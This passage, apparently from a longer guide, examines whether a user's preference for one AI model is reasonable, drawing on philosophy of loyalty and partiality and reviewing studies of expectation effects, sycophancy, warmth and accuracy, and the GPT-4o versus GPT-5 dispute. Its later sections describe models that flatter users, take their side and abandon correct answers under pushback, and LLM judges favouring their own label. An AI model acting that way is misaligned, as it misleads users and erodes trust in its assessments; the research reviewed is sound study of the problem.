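So far we have treated A as a set of useful or pleasant qualities, which implies that a model with better qualities should replace it. But people don't exchange an old friend for a wittier one, and some philosophers think this reluctance is justified, for things as well as people.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argued for a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. A person may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them. One of his examples of the first is a fine statue. Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, explains Cohen's thought that anyone who would happily destroy the statue to make a slightly better one has treated it as a mere container for beauty. The grant writer's hard year fits the second case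 better, because A has a relation to her that it has to nobody else.

Cohen did not think that people should keep things at any price. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, expresses the limit as an inequality. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight the existing thing gets for being the particular thing it is. A person should then replace it only if

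*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Cohen himself called conservatism "an expensive taste", since whoever has it will forgo improvements up to the size of Δ(*x*). The grant writer can't calculate Δ(*x*), but she can ask what she would give up to work with a model she is fond of. She might gladly spend a few extra minutes correcting each draft. Losing a grant would be much harder to justify, because the charity would bear the loss.

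Cohen's argument applies less well to her choice than it first appears. He worried about destroying valuable things, and A will not stop existing because one customer leaves. The argument applies better to a company's decision to withdraw a model, though even then the company could keep the weights.

It is also unclear what the particular thing would be, since many copies of a model can run at once, whereas a statue is one object. Nebel points out that nobody has reason to preserve a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available, perhaps because people value a type of sensation rather than a particular instance of it. If the grant writer values A for its easy, funny conversation, another model could supply that. The user who wrote that without GPT-4o his companion was "not Rui" evidently valued something more particular.

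Bader raises the further problem that the replacement also gains extra weight once it exists. After a year with B, the grant writer might have as much reason to stay with B as she now has to stay with A. She would then be glad of a change she had dreaded. Her reluctance does count against switching, but she shouldn't assume it will last.

Nebel also discusses Samuel Scheffler's view, which fits the grant writer's case more closely. Scheffler holds that people have reason to preserve things they themselves value, provided those things are worth valuing, and that they can value only what they are acquainted with. This would explain why some GPT-4o users wanted the old model back after GPT-5 replaced it, whereas Cohen's principle, taken strictly, favours whatever exists now. But on Scheffler's view, the grant writer would still have to decide how much her attachment should count against B's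 advantages.

Niko Kolodny's theory of love offers a different defence. It responds to a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) calls "trading up". If someone loves a person for their wit and kindness, they seem to have a reason to leave when they meet someone wittier and kinder. Kolodny argued in 2003 that love consists mainly in valuing a relationship. A stranger may be wittier, but the lover has no relationship with them. If this applied to the grant writer, she could reasonably prefer A even if it weren't the best model, as long as she had a relationship with it.

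A user who prefers model A may not have a relationship with it. Protasi's *Loving People For Who They Are* quotes Kolodny's definition of a friendship or romance as an "ongoing pattern of concern", and A may have no concern for her. If A mentions a hard year she had, this is probably because the assistant's software stored what she wrote about it.

Protasi argues that unreturned love can have both reasons and value, disagreeing with Kolodny, who dismissed it as "futile pining". She imagines Luvell, a gay man in a community that rejects homosexuality, who loves his married, heterosexual best friend, Belo. Luvell sees Belo's good qualities clearly and cares about him whether or not Belo loves him back.

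Protasi's defence gives the grant writer only limited help. She bases Luvell's reasons on Belo's qualities, including those that only someone in Luvell's position can properly appreciate. If the grant writer's bond is also based on A's qualities, she again faces the puzzle about trading up and has to explain why a model with more of those qualities couldn't replace A. If the bond is based on a relationship, A has to be capable of having one. Belo is also a person who can flourish or suffer, and it is uncertain whether a model can do either.

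She could more modestly defend her preference by valuing the history without supposing that A took part in it as a friend would. People keep the desk at which they wrote their first book, and they can do so without any mistaken belief about the desk. The history gives her a reason to be fond of A and to be sorry when it goes, but hardly a reason to trust it with a budget that B would get right.

A bond that comes with the loneliness and dependence found among some heavy users of ChatGPT isn't reasonable just because the feeling is sincere. The philosopher Neera Badhwar discussed a theory of love that seemed to forbid ever leaving someone, whoever they became, and wrote that such devotion "cannot be understood as love at all rather than addiction". If A kept the grant writer up at night or took the place of her friends, she should be able to give A up.

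### Whether loyalty may bias belief

If the bond is harmless, might loyalty entitle the grant writer to think better of A than the evidence supports? Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller have each argued that friendship can require this kind of bias. Flowerree's *Epistemic Partiality* sums up their position as "A good friend is a bad believer".

In Stroud's example, you hear that your friend Sam romanced someone and then cut off all contact. If Sam were a stranger, you would believe it. Because Sam is your friend, you look for other explanations, question the person who told you, and end up with a kinder view. Stroud thinks a good friend ought to respond this way, partly because friendship depends on thinking well of your friend's character and partly because it commits you to taking their side.

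Keller's example is closer to the grant writer's case because it concerns the quality of someone's writing. Rebecca writes poetry, and Keller thinks that her friend Eric should be open to seeing the poems as she does, although their friendship is no evidence that the poems are good. In *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (2013), Jason Kawall says more generally that good friends look for favourable interpretations that they wouldn't apply to strangers. The grant writer may already do this with A, since she blames her own vague instructions when A invents a statistic but blames B when B does.

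Many philosophers doubt that friendship requires biased belief even between people. Flowerree describes several of their replies. Some hold that friends appreciate each other as they are, and so must pay attention to the evidence. Kawall observes that people hope their best friends will accept them with their flaws, which a friend can do only after noticing the flaws. Katherine Hawley argues that friends owe each other trust, which she regards as a commitment rather than a belief. These replies fit the grant writer's case, because she can stick with A while admitting that it is bad at budgets.

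Another reply is that Stroud's good friend needn't be biased, because someone who knows Sam well has evidence that a stranger lacks. The grant writer has such evidence too. She may have found that A's odd budget tables usually come from a badly pasted spreadsheet, and she is entitled to use that knowledge. But B's mistakes may have equally innocent explanations she hasn't had time to discover. To compare the two fairly, she has to either investigate both models' errors or count them all.

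Even if Stroud and Keller are right about people, their argument doesn't transfer easily to models. Some philosophers who favour partiality say that you can wrong a friend just by believing something bad about them. Sam could reasonably be hurt by such a belief, but it is hard to see whom the grant writer would wrong by concluding, after counting, that A is poor at arithmetic.

Flowerree asks whether other commitments could also call for biased belief, and suggests that a good Yankees fan should perhaps believe that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. The fan's optimism is harmless until he bets on the game. Each of the grant writer's applications is like a bet, and the charity bears the risk. Loyalty may give her a reason to keep using A and to be patient with its mistakes, but it can't justify underestimating how many it makes.

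### Conditions for a reasonable preference

The grant writer doesn't need all five reasons to hold up. One may be enough, and it may justify using A for some purposes only. If B proves more accurate, for example, she could prepare budgets with B and go on talking through ideas with A. Her preference is reasonable if the reasons she relies on meet the conditions that apply to them:

- She supports any factual claim with a check that doesn't depend on her impression, and would give the claim up if the check went against it.
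- She treats her taste as a guide to what she enjoys, and not to what is accurate or what funders will like.
- She compares the time that B would take to learn with the time it is likely to save before its maker withdraws it, and ignores the time already spent on A.
- Her bond with A does her no harm, she could end it if it did, and other people don't bear its costs.
- She would give another company the same credit for the same conduct.
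- She doesn't use affection, familiarity or approval of the maker as evidence that A does better work.

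## How reputation and expectations shape the impression a model makes

People usually hear about an AI model before they use it, from a launch announcement, a ranking or a colleague. What they were told or believed beforehand can change how they judge the model, which is called an *expectation effect*. Research so far shows that a description can greatly change what people expect from a tool, but it probably has much less influence on how they rate the tool after using it.

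Researchers call the influence of expectations on a user's impression a placebo effect, after patients who feel better when they take a sugar pill they believe is medicine. In an early chatbot study at the MIT Media Lab, reported by Scientific American, people who expected a caring chatbot described a more positive interaction. Expectations can also change the chatbot's answers, because people's beliefs affect what they type and the chatbot responds to it.

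### The "Rating the Pitch" experiment

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people hear that a model is stronger or weaker than it is. They recruited 162 Americans who take part in paid online studies and gave each person one of six models: three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Public rankings ordered each company's three models from weakest to strongest.

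Before starting work, participants saw a page introducing their model with a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, and comparing it with others from the same company. The researchers paired every real model with every description from its family, so a person using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5. This made nine combinations for each company, with nine people in each. A third of participants saw an accurate page (the Matched group), a third saw the page of a stronger model (Oversold) and a third saw the page of a weaker one (Undersold).

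Everyone then did the same three tasks in the same order, and the researchers asked them to spend at least five minutes on each. They tried to recreate a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job at a furniture dealer, and made up funny acronyms from sets of letters such as CRTW. The best entry in each task earned ten dollars.

Before and after the session, participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale and its intelligence on a seven-point scale. They also rated their confidence before and after each task, and said whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. GPT-5 scored the finished work.

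| Group | Real models used | Expected usefulness and ease (1–5) | Expected intelligence (1–7) | Change in ratings after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 36 people had the weakest, 18 the middle | 4.21 | 5.46 | Fell |
| Matched | 18 people had each tier | 4.05 | 5.33 | Fell slightly |
| Undersold | 18 people had the middle, 36 the strongest | 3.96 | 4.79 | Rose |

The Oversold group expected more than the Undersold group on both scales. On intelligence, most of the difference came from the Undersold group's low expectations, while the Oversold group expected hardly more than the Matched group. An unflattering description seems to have lowered expectations more than a flattering one raised them.

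According to the published procedure, participants gave their first ratings before they saw the page. If they did, the page can't have caused the differences. But a gap as large as the one in expected intelligence would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments, so it is more likely that the write-up has the order wrong.

The quality of the finished work depended on which model people were really using. Each step up in tier raised the scores by 0.44 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person), while the description of the model made no statistically significant difference. People didn't get better work out of GPT-3.5 when they believed it was GPT-5. When the researchers analysed the tasks separately, the real tier mattered for the messages and the acronyms but made no clear difference to the pictures.

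People also worked with the model differently, especially on the acronyms. The Oversold group sent more messages than the Undersold group, and its messages were shorter and closer together. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions. But the Oversold group had weaker models, and may have kept asking because the answers were poor. The difference may have been largest on the acronyms because that task was so open-ended, or because it came last and people had had longer to become frustrated.

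### Whether the description still mattered after use

After the session, the Oversold group lowered its ratings and the Undersold group raised them. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close, and they conclude that users are still rating how the model was presented to them rather than the model itself.

It is hard to check whether the description still affected ratings after people had used the model, because the researchers report only how much the ratings changed, not each group's average rating after use. If the description stopped mattering completely once people had tried the model, all the groups that used GPT-4 would give it the same average final rating. Ratings from people who had read that it was GPT-5 would start high and fall, and ratings from people who had read that it was GPT-3.5 would start low and rise. The researchers found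 this pattern. Among people who used equally strong models, ratings rose more the further the page had understated the model's strength. But a lasting expectation effect could also produce this pattern, so the changes don't show whether the effect lasted or wore off within the hour.

Average final ratings for the three groups would help, but they could mislead because two thirds of the Oversold group had one of the weakest models and nobody in it had one of the strongest. Higher ratings from this group would still be strong evidence of a lasting effect, but the real difference between the models could explain lower ones. It would be fairest to compare people who used the same model under different descriptions.

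The researchers also looked for what predicted the change in a person's ratings. The quality of the work had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in rated usefulness and 0.11 with the change in rated intelligence, neither distinguishable from zero. The corresponding correlations were 0.47 and 0.50 for having one's expectations met, and 0.47 and 0.36 for gaining confidence during the tasks. The researchers therefore argue that people's opinion of a model changes because of the experience of using it rather than its output.

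The scoring is too unreliable to support such a firm conclusion. Three people rated a sample of the work, and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.30 on average. The correlation was 0.58 for the pictures, 0.17 for the messages and 0.16 for the acronyms. The human raters agreed with one another no more than they did with GPT-5, since people differ about what is funny or persuasive.

Unreliable scores hide real relationships. If the scoring errors are random, then roughly

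observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between the scores and real quality.

Suppose that quality had a correlation of 0.4 with the change in people's ratings, and that GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.3 with quality. The study would then find a correlation of about 0.12 between the scores and the change in ratings. It found 0.11 for intelligence, and with 162 people even the −0.01 for usefulness could differ from 0.12 by chance. There is some reason to trust the scores, since they were good enough to detect differences between the tiers, and averaging three tasks should have made them more reliable than any single one. Still, people's opinions may have followed the quality of the work moderately or hardly at all, and we can't tell which from this study.

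The successful predictors have a different problem: they closely resemble what they predict. Someone who says a model exceeded their expectations, and then rates it higher than they did beforehand, has nearly answered the same question twice. Morabito and colleagues reply that they asked the questions at different times and on different scales. That helps, but both answers still compare the model with what the person expected.

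After each task, the confidence questions asked people whether they had succeeded at it using the chatbot. Someone who thought their acronyms were hilarious would say yes, however GPT-5 rated them. Participants may therefore have been judging the model by their own opinion of its output.

### An ordinary mouse described as AI

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) describes a smaller experiment and does publish ratings from after use. "AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a product contains. In the experiment, 28 students each used an ordinary computer mouse under three descriptions, in one of six possible orders. Their ratings after use hardly differed between the descriptions.

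In one round, the students knew the mouse was ordinary. In another, the researchers told them an AI was predicting their movements and smoothing out the jerky ones. In the remaining round, they rested their left hand on a sensor that supposedly let an AI adjust the mouse to their heart rate and perspiration. Neither AI existed, and the sensor measured nothing. To make the story convincing, the researchers staged a small technical fault and asked students to take off their watches. When the researchers asked at the end, no student had suspected deception.

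The task was to click on targets of different sizes at different distances. According to Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing movements, the difficulty of hitting a target of width *W* at distance *D* is log₂(2*D*/*W*), measured in bits. A target 40 pixels wide and 640 pixels away has a difficulty of 5 bits. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives the person's speed, so someone who hits this target in one second works at 5 bits per second. The researchers also adjusted this speed for accuracy.

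| Description of the mouse | Expected performance (1–7) | Workload (0–100) | Usability (0–100) | Speed (bits per second) | Missed clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.61 | 39.2 | 83.2 | 5.54 | 9.0% |
| AI predicts movements | 5.57 | 37.6 | 82.7 | 5.57 | 8.2% |
| AI reads body signals | 5.64 | 35.7 | 73.3 | 5.60 | 9.0% |

The students expected to do much better with AI, by about two points out of seven. Afterwards, their clicking and their ratings of workload and usability showed no reliable difference. They rated usability about ten points lower with the sensor. The difference was significant in one statistical test, but not in another that suited the data better. Some students disliked having to concentrate on the hand resting on the sensor.

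In interviews, however, students called the mouse "smoother" and "faster" when they believed an AI was predicting their movements. One was pleased not to have to make such large hand movements, while another wondered whether they had simply had more practice by then. The expectation may have affected how students talked about the mouse but not how they answered the questionnaires.

Von Felten and colleagues review earlier experiments, which gave mixed results. In one, people who believed that an AI was adapting a task to them rated their performance higher before and after the task, although they did no better. In another, players found a game more immersive when they were told that it involved AI. Studies using the same questionnaires about workload and usability have mostly found no difference.

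### Why the results differ

The results of the chatbot and mouse experiments may differ less than the papers' titles suggest. Both found that a description changed what people expected. In the chatbot experiment, Morabito's group also concludes that the effect lasted, but its published figures would look much the same if the effect had faded, as it apparently did with the mouse.

If the effect did last with the chatbots, this may be because their output is harder to judge. An experienced mouse user can see at once whether the pointer has landed on the target, but it is much harder to tell whether a job application is persuasive, so a reader may rely on what they have heard about the model that wrote it. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it, and the experiments differed in their descriptions as well as their tools. The students heard a technical explanation of how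 an AI was helping them, whereas the chatbot users saw scores that compared their model with others.

The mouse experiment also had only enough people to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, and would usually miss a much smaller one. A far larger experiment suggests that smaller effects exist. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 2,610 people who had discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Everyone used the same chatbot, but some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong.

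The warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness and objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. A longer warning, which mentioned harm to relationships and well-being, also lowered the rated quality of the answers by 0.14 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw no banner would rate the answers above one who saw the longer warning about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect.

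A study of 28 people could easily miss effects this small. But the warnings differ somewhat from a reputation because they stayed on the screen throughout the conversation and were true. People who know that a chatbot tends to agree with them may notice it doing so, in which case their lower ratings reflect better judgement rather than bias.

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found a similar pattern when 365 people chose between a large model and an "eco-friendly" small one. Those who chose the small model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower, although both groups wrote similar prompts. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. Their study is weaker evidence than the banners because participants picked their own model, and those who picked the small one may have differed in other ways.

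### Comparing a famous model with an obscure one

Suppose model A is famous and the grant writer had never heard of model B until a colleague mentioned it. Her expectations could bias her in either direction. She might read a confident paragraph as expertise if A wrote it but as bluffing if B did. Or she might expect so much of A that an ordinary draft disappoints her, while a similar draft from B pleasantly surprises her. She doesn't know which of these has happened, so she can't correct for A's fame by taking a point off its rating.

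Someone comparing two models should be wary of any verdict that measures a model against her expectations, such as "surprisingly good" or "not as clever as people say". A model can be surprisingly good and still be worse than the other, so she has to compare their drafts side by side. People also expect more as models improve, so a model can begin to disappoint them without having changed.

If expectations have only a small effect after use, they are unlikely to hide a big difference between the models. B's obscurity won't matter much if B consistently stays within the word limit and A consistently exceeds it. But A's reputation alone might account for a slight preference for A.

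The grant writer also has to use both models the same way. If she expects little of B, she may explain everything to it carefully, as the Undersold group perhaps did, or give up after one poor answer when she would have let A try again. Giving both models the same instructions and the same number of attempts removes these differences.

Her sense that the work went well is weak evidence that it did. In the chatbot experiment, people's gains in confidence correlated only weakly (0.21) with the scores for their work, and programmers can feel faster with AI even when they are measurably slower. Counting errors is a better check, provided she searches A's drafts as thoroughly as B's. She is more likely to check a statistic if she already suspects the model that supplied it.

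Asking another AI model to choose between the drafts won't solve her problem either if that model can see who wrote them. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged answers with no names, true names or false names attached. Ratings of how informative an answer was rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when it was falsely labelled with the judge's own name. The names need to be removed before she or a model judges the drafts, as in a blind test.

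## How warmth and flattery affect judgements of quality

People tend to rate an AI model's answers more highly when it takes their side, even if most other people would say they were in the wrong. A friendly tone seems to matter less than agreement, and flattery that people notice can lower their opinion of a model. These findings are relevant to the dispute over GPT-4o, which admirers praised for its warmth and critics said flattered users. GPT-5 seems to have been less warm, but people who compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which split almost evenly over which was better.

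*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being accurate or giving useful criticism. Suppose the grant writer shows both models a section on what her project will achieve. Model A calls it a moving case for funding and suggests a stronger verb. Model B points out that she has promised results nobody could measure. She will probably enjoy A's answer more, and she may also rate it higher for quality, even though B found the fault that could lose her the grant.

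### When manner is part of quality

Sometimes the tone of an answer is what the user needs. A cold letter of condolence is bad even if it is accurate, and someone who wants to complain about their boss may not need advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* that even sycophantic AI gives people immediate emotional support. But they also conclude from five studies, one of which lasted three weeks, that it makes dealing with other people feel like more effort.

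The grant writer has to distinguish the tone of the application from the tone A uses with her. Funders will read the application, so its tone is part of its quality, but they will never see A's remark that she has a gift for this. The remark may keep her working late at night, which she can count as a benefit of using A, but she can't use it to judge her chances of getting the grant.

### The Duke study

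*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a Duke University study, compared four personas of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no persona prompt, and system prompts defined the other three. The objective persona was told to correct the user's mistakes and keep its position unless the user gave it a reason to change. The mildly sycophantic persona was told to agree first and raise any concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic one was told never to say that the user was wrong.

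| Persona | Accepted the user's assumptions | Accuracy on general knowledge | Accuracy after the user argued back | Average gain in email score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 50% | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

All four personas did about equally well on general knowledge when nobody challenged them, but they differed when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The strongly sycophantic persona ended up with the right answer only 8.7% of the time, as expected given its instructions to back down. The baseline's 59.6% is more worrying because it had no such instructions.

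Naveed and Fain had 200 Americans discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, each with one randomly assigned persona. Participants then rated the assistant out of five. The objective persona averaged 3.66 for treating their views respectfully, and the strongly sycophantic one averaged 4.47. Average satisfaction was 3.76 with the objective persona and 4.41 with the baseline, while average trust was 3.73 and 4.26 respectively. Neither sycophantic persona did significantly better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already quite agreeable.

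Another 198 people each wrote two emails, including one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones. They wrote a first draft alone, asked their persona for feedback at least twice and revised. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the drafts without being told which persona had helped. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average, and final quality did not differ detectably between personas.

This doesn't show that flattery is harmless to writing. The margins of error are wide enough to allow differences of up to about 0.2 points from the baseline, or two thirds of the average gain. All four personas also had the same extra instructions to look for problems in the drafts, which may have made their feedback more alike. Most participants rated their own English as advanced, so they may not have needed much help with a short complaint.

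The "accuracy-approval gap" in the title also needs careful reading, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. They measured accuracy with a simulated user and questions that had right answers, and approval with ratings from real people discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree. The study therefore doesn't show people preferring a wrong answer to a right one. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that it also can't separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. They also instructed the objective persona to be brief, skip unnecessary praise and point out flaws that nobody had asked about, so participants may have disliked its brusqueness more than its independence.

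In one of their benchmarks, when a user said "I really like" a piece of writing or mathematics, the baseline's feedback became more positive in about 95% of the cases where there was a difference, compared with 65% for the objective persona. The grant writer should therefore ask for criticism of a draft before she tells either model what she thinks of it.

### Whether people reward agreement or friendliness

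Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of agreement and tone separately in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a personal conflict taken from a Reddit forum, where users had judged the person in that position to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-sounding style or a neutral one. Participants rated the defending replies 0.64 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, while style made no reliable difference.

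This evidence comes closer than the Duke study to showing that people prefer a worse answer, because most readers of the story would have called the better-rated reply mistaken. Across three experiments with 2,405 people, participants rated replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality when the replies took their side. In one experiment, they rated a reply 0.64 points higher when they believed a human had written it, so expectations could affect ratings about as much as agreement does.

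In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions in the preprint of the same research. They told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The critical version wasn't necessarily more accurate, since nobody had established who was in the wrong. There was also no even-handed version, which people might have liked better than either.

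Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people invented conflicts at work or at home, followed by replies at five levels from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell once the replies became flattering, more steeply for conflicts at work. In conflicts over personal relationships, participants found the most gushing replies warmer than the merely flattering ones.

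So people do not always reward more praise. But they may find flattery easier to spot in a story than in a conversation about themselves. If so, the results understate how much flattery they would accept.

Agreement without praise may be harder to notice. In Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot that either came round to their opinion or stayed balanced, and either complimented them or kept a neutral tone. Coming round to people's opinion made the chatbot seem less authentic and lowered their trust when it also complimented them, but had the opposite effect when its tone was neutral.

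Stanford University (2026) reports that the chatbots in Cheng's experiments rarely told users outright that they were "right", and tended to support them in neutral, academic-sounding language. Participants considered the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions equally objective. If the grant writer looks only for compliments and exclamation marks, she will miss this kind of sycophancy.

A and B may also flatter her to different degrees. Yu and Rau had ten current models reply to 20 real conflicts and then score one another's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most, and GPT-5.4 was in between. The scores came from models rather than people, but the differences are large enough that a preference for one model over another could partly be a preference for agreement.

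### What agreement does to certainty

Sycophancy can also make people more sure of themselves, which makes a flattering answer harder to judge. After a live chat with the agreeing model, Cheng's participants rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who had talked to the disapproving model, and they were less willing to apologise or make amends. Among people who read the imagined conflicts, a warm style did not change the effect.

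Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found much the same in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots made them less extreme and less certain. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased.

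Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the third experiment divided the chatbots further. Some gave facts on one side of the question, and others only validated or challenged the participant. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the change in participants' certainty, and validation for their enjoyment.

If this holds outside politics, A's compliments may be the less dangerous part of its answers. The grant writer can enjoy being told that her project is inspiring without believing that a funder will pay for it. She is more likely to go wrong if A, without sounding flattering, gives her four sensible reasons why the funder will like the project but leaves out the funder's rule against paying salaries.

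The Duke study found weaker effects on certainty. Average changes in confidence did not differ significantly between personas. Participants became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the baseline, but the overall test for this difference fell just short of significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they examined. The effects may have been smaller because their baseline is a more realistic comparison than a chatbot told to disagree.

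### Whether warmth makes a model less accurate

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that a model's warmth can affect its answers, not only how people rate them. They took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the AI's side to be warmer while keeping the content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then compared each model with its original version on questions about general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

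The warmer versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also trained two of the models on colder, more concise rewrites of the same conversations. Those versions were about as accurate as the originals and sometimes more so, so the extra training itself probably did not cause the added errors.

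Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company could make a model friendlier without its usual tests showing a problem. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, which is closer to what a user does by choosing a "Friendly" setting, had a weaker and less consistent effect in the two models tested.

All of these comparisons were between versions of the same model, so they don't show that the warmer of two different models is less accurate. A good warm model can easily be more accurate than a mediocre cold one, and A may be both friendlier and better at budgets than B. Still, the grant writer should check A's facts with particular care on days when she has told it how she feels.

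### Whether GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o

Many of the people who protested in August 2025 called GPT-5 cold or robotic. They knew which model they were using and had just lost the previous one, so their complaints can't show how much of the difference was in the answers themselves. Two comparisons hid the models' names.

Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings and training data to AI developers, paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations. The evaluators wrote prompts on personal subjects, such as sensitive life advice or venting about a bad day. GPT-4o and GPT-5 replied under the labels "Model A" and "Model B", which changed at random. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and 9% were ties.

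Surge AI first says that evaluators "slightly preferred" GPT-4o but later calls this a "clear preference", which is too strong. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 408 conversations to GPT-5's 366. If the two models were equally popular and every conversation were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. The evidence for a preference is weaker still because the conversations weren't fully independent. Many evaluators held more than one, and a person who liked GPT-4o's style once would probably like it again.

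Evaluators' comments on particular qualities support the protesters better than the overall vote does. Evaluators flagged more than half of both models' answers as robotic, but GPT-4o did clearly better, and they praised its human phrasing and emojis. They also tended to find it more emotionally intelligent. But they marked it down for sycophancy in 9% of conversations, compared with 2% for GPT-5, and some felt that it was trying to get rid of them because it seldom asked a follow-up question.

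The same difference in manner could lead one evaluator to prefer GPT-4o and another to prefer GPT-5. One felt that GPT-4o had sensed the vulnerability in a prompt and answered like a friend. Another wrote about a run of failed dates, and GPT-4o told them they were worthy of love just as they were. They preferred GPT-5's response, which suggested working on self-awareness and asking friends for honest feedback. An average over 490 people is little help in deciding which model either of these evaluators should use.

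The other comparison was a website where anyone could choose between unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 over 5, 10 or 20 rounds. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of people who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5. Those who used AI for emotional support or creative work often still favoured GPT-4o.

The site's results can't show which model was more popular, because people chose whether to take the test and whether to post their result. Someone who had publicly defended GPT-4o might not post that they had voted for GPT-5. The site's anonymous creator had also told both models to answer briefly and without formatting, because they were otherwise too easy to tell apart. This was sensible for a blind test, but it removed much of the style people were arguing about. Surge AI doesn't describe giving any such instruction, so evaluators who knew GPT-4o well may have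 recognised it by its emojis.

### Whether the newer models lost their empathy

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint by scoring the models' answers rather than asking people which they liked. They wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, in which a user describes, for example, panic attacks, a recent bereavement or romantic feelings for the AI. They ran each conversation five times on each of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 answers. An automatic scorer rated every answer out of ten on six qualities.

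| Quality (score out of 10) | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, and the newer models had slightly higher averages. The newer models were significantly better at noticing that a user might be in danger but worse at avoiding risky advice. Crisis detection differed most in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score fell to 3.6 in the second and third messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

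Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy. The scores can't establish that, because no users took part. Keeman and Keeman also suggest that GPT-4o's less predictable answers gave people a few memorable moments of understanding. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and nobody campaigned for its return. They reply that few people used o4-mini for personal conversations. That may be true, but it leaves their explanation untested.

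A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the models were equally empathetic. If we treat the 70 conversations with each model as independent, the published averages and spreads suggest that GPT-5-mini's true score was somewhere between 0.1 points lower than GPT-4o's and 0.3 points higher. This does count against a large fall in whatever the scorer measures. It is less clear that the scorer measures what people missed:

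- The scorer is itself an AI model with a set of written criteria, and Keeman and Keeman had not yet compared its ratings with those of human clinicians. The first author's company developed and runs it.
- The median empathy score was 9 out of 10 for every model. With so little room at the top, an answer that people found unusually moving could score hardly higher than a competent one.
- GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for the protesters, and it may have a different manner.
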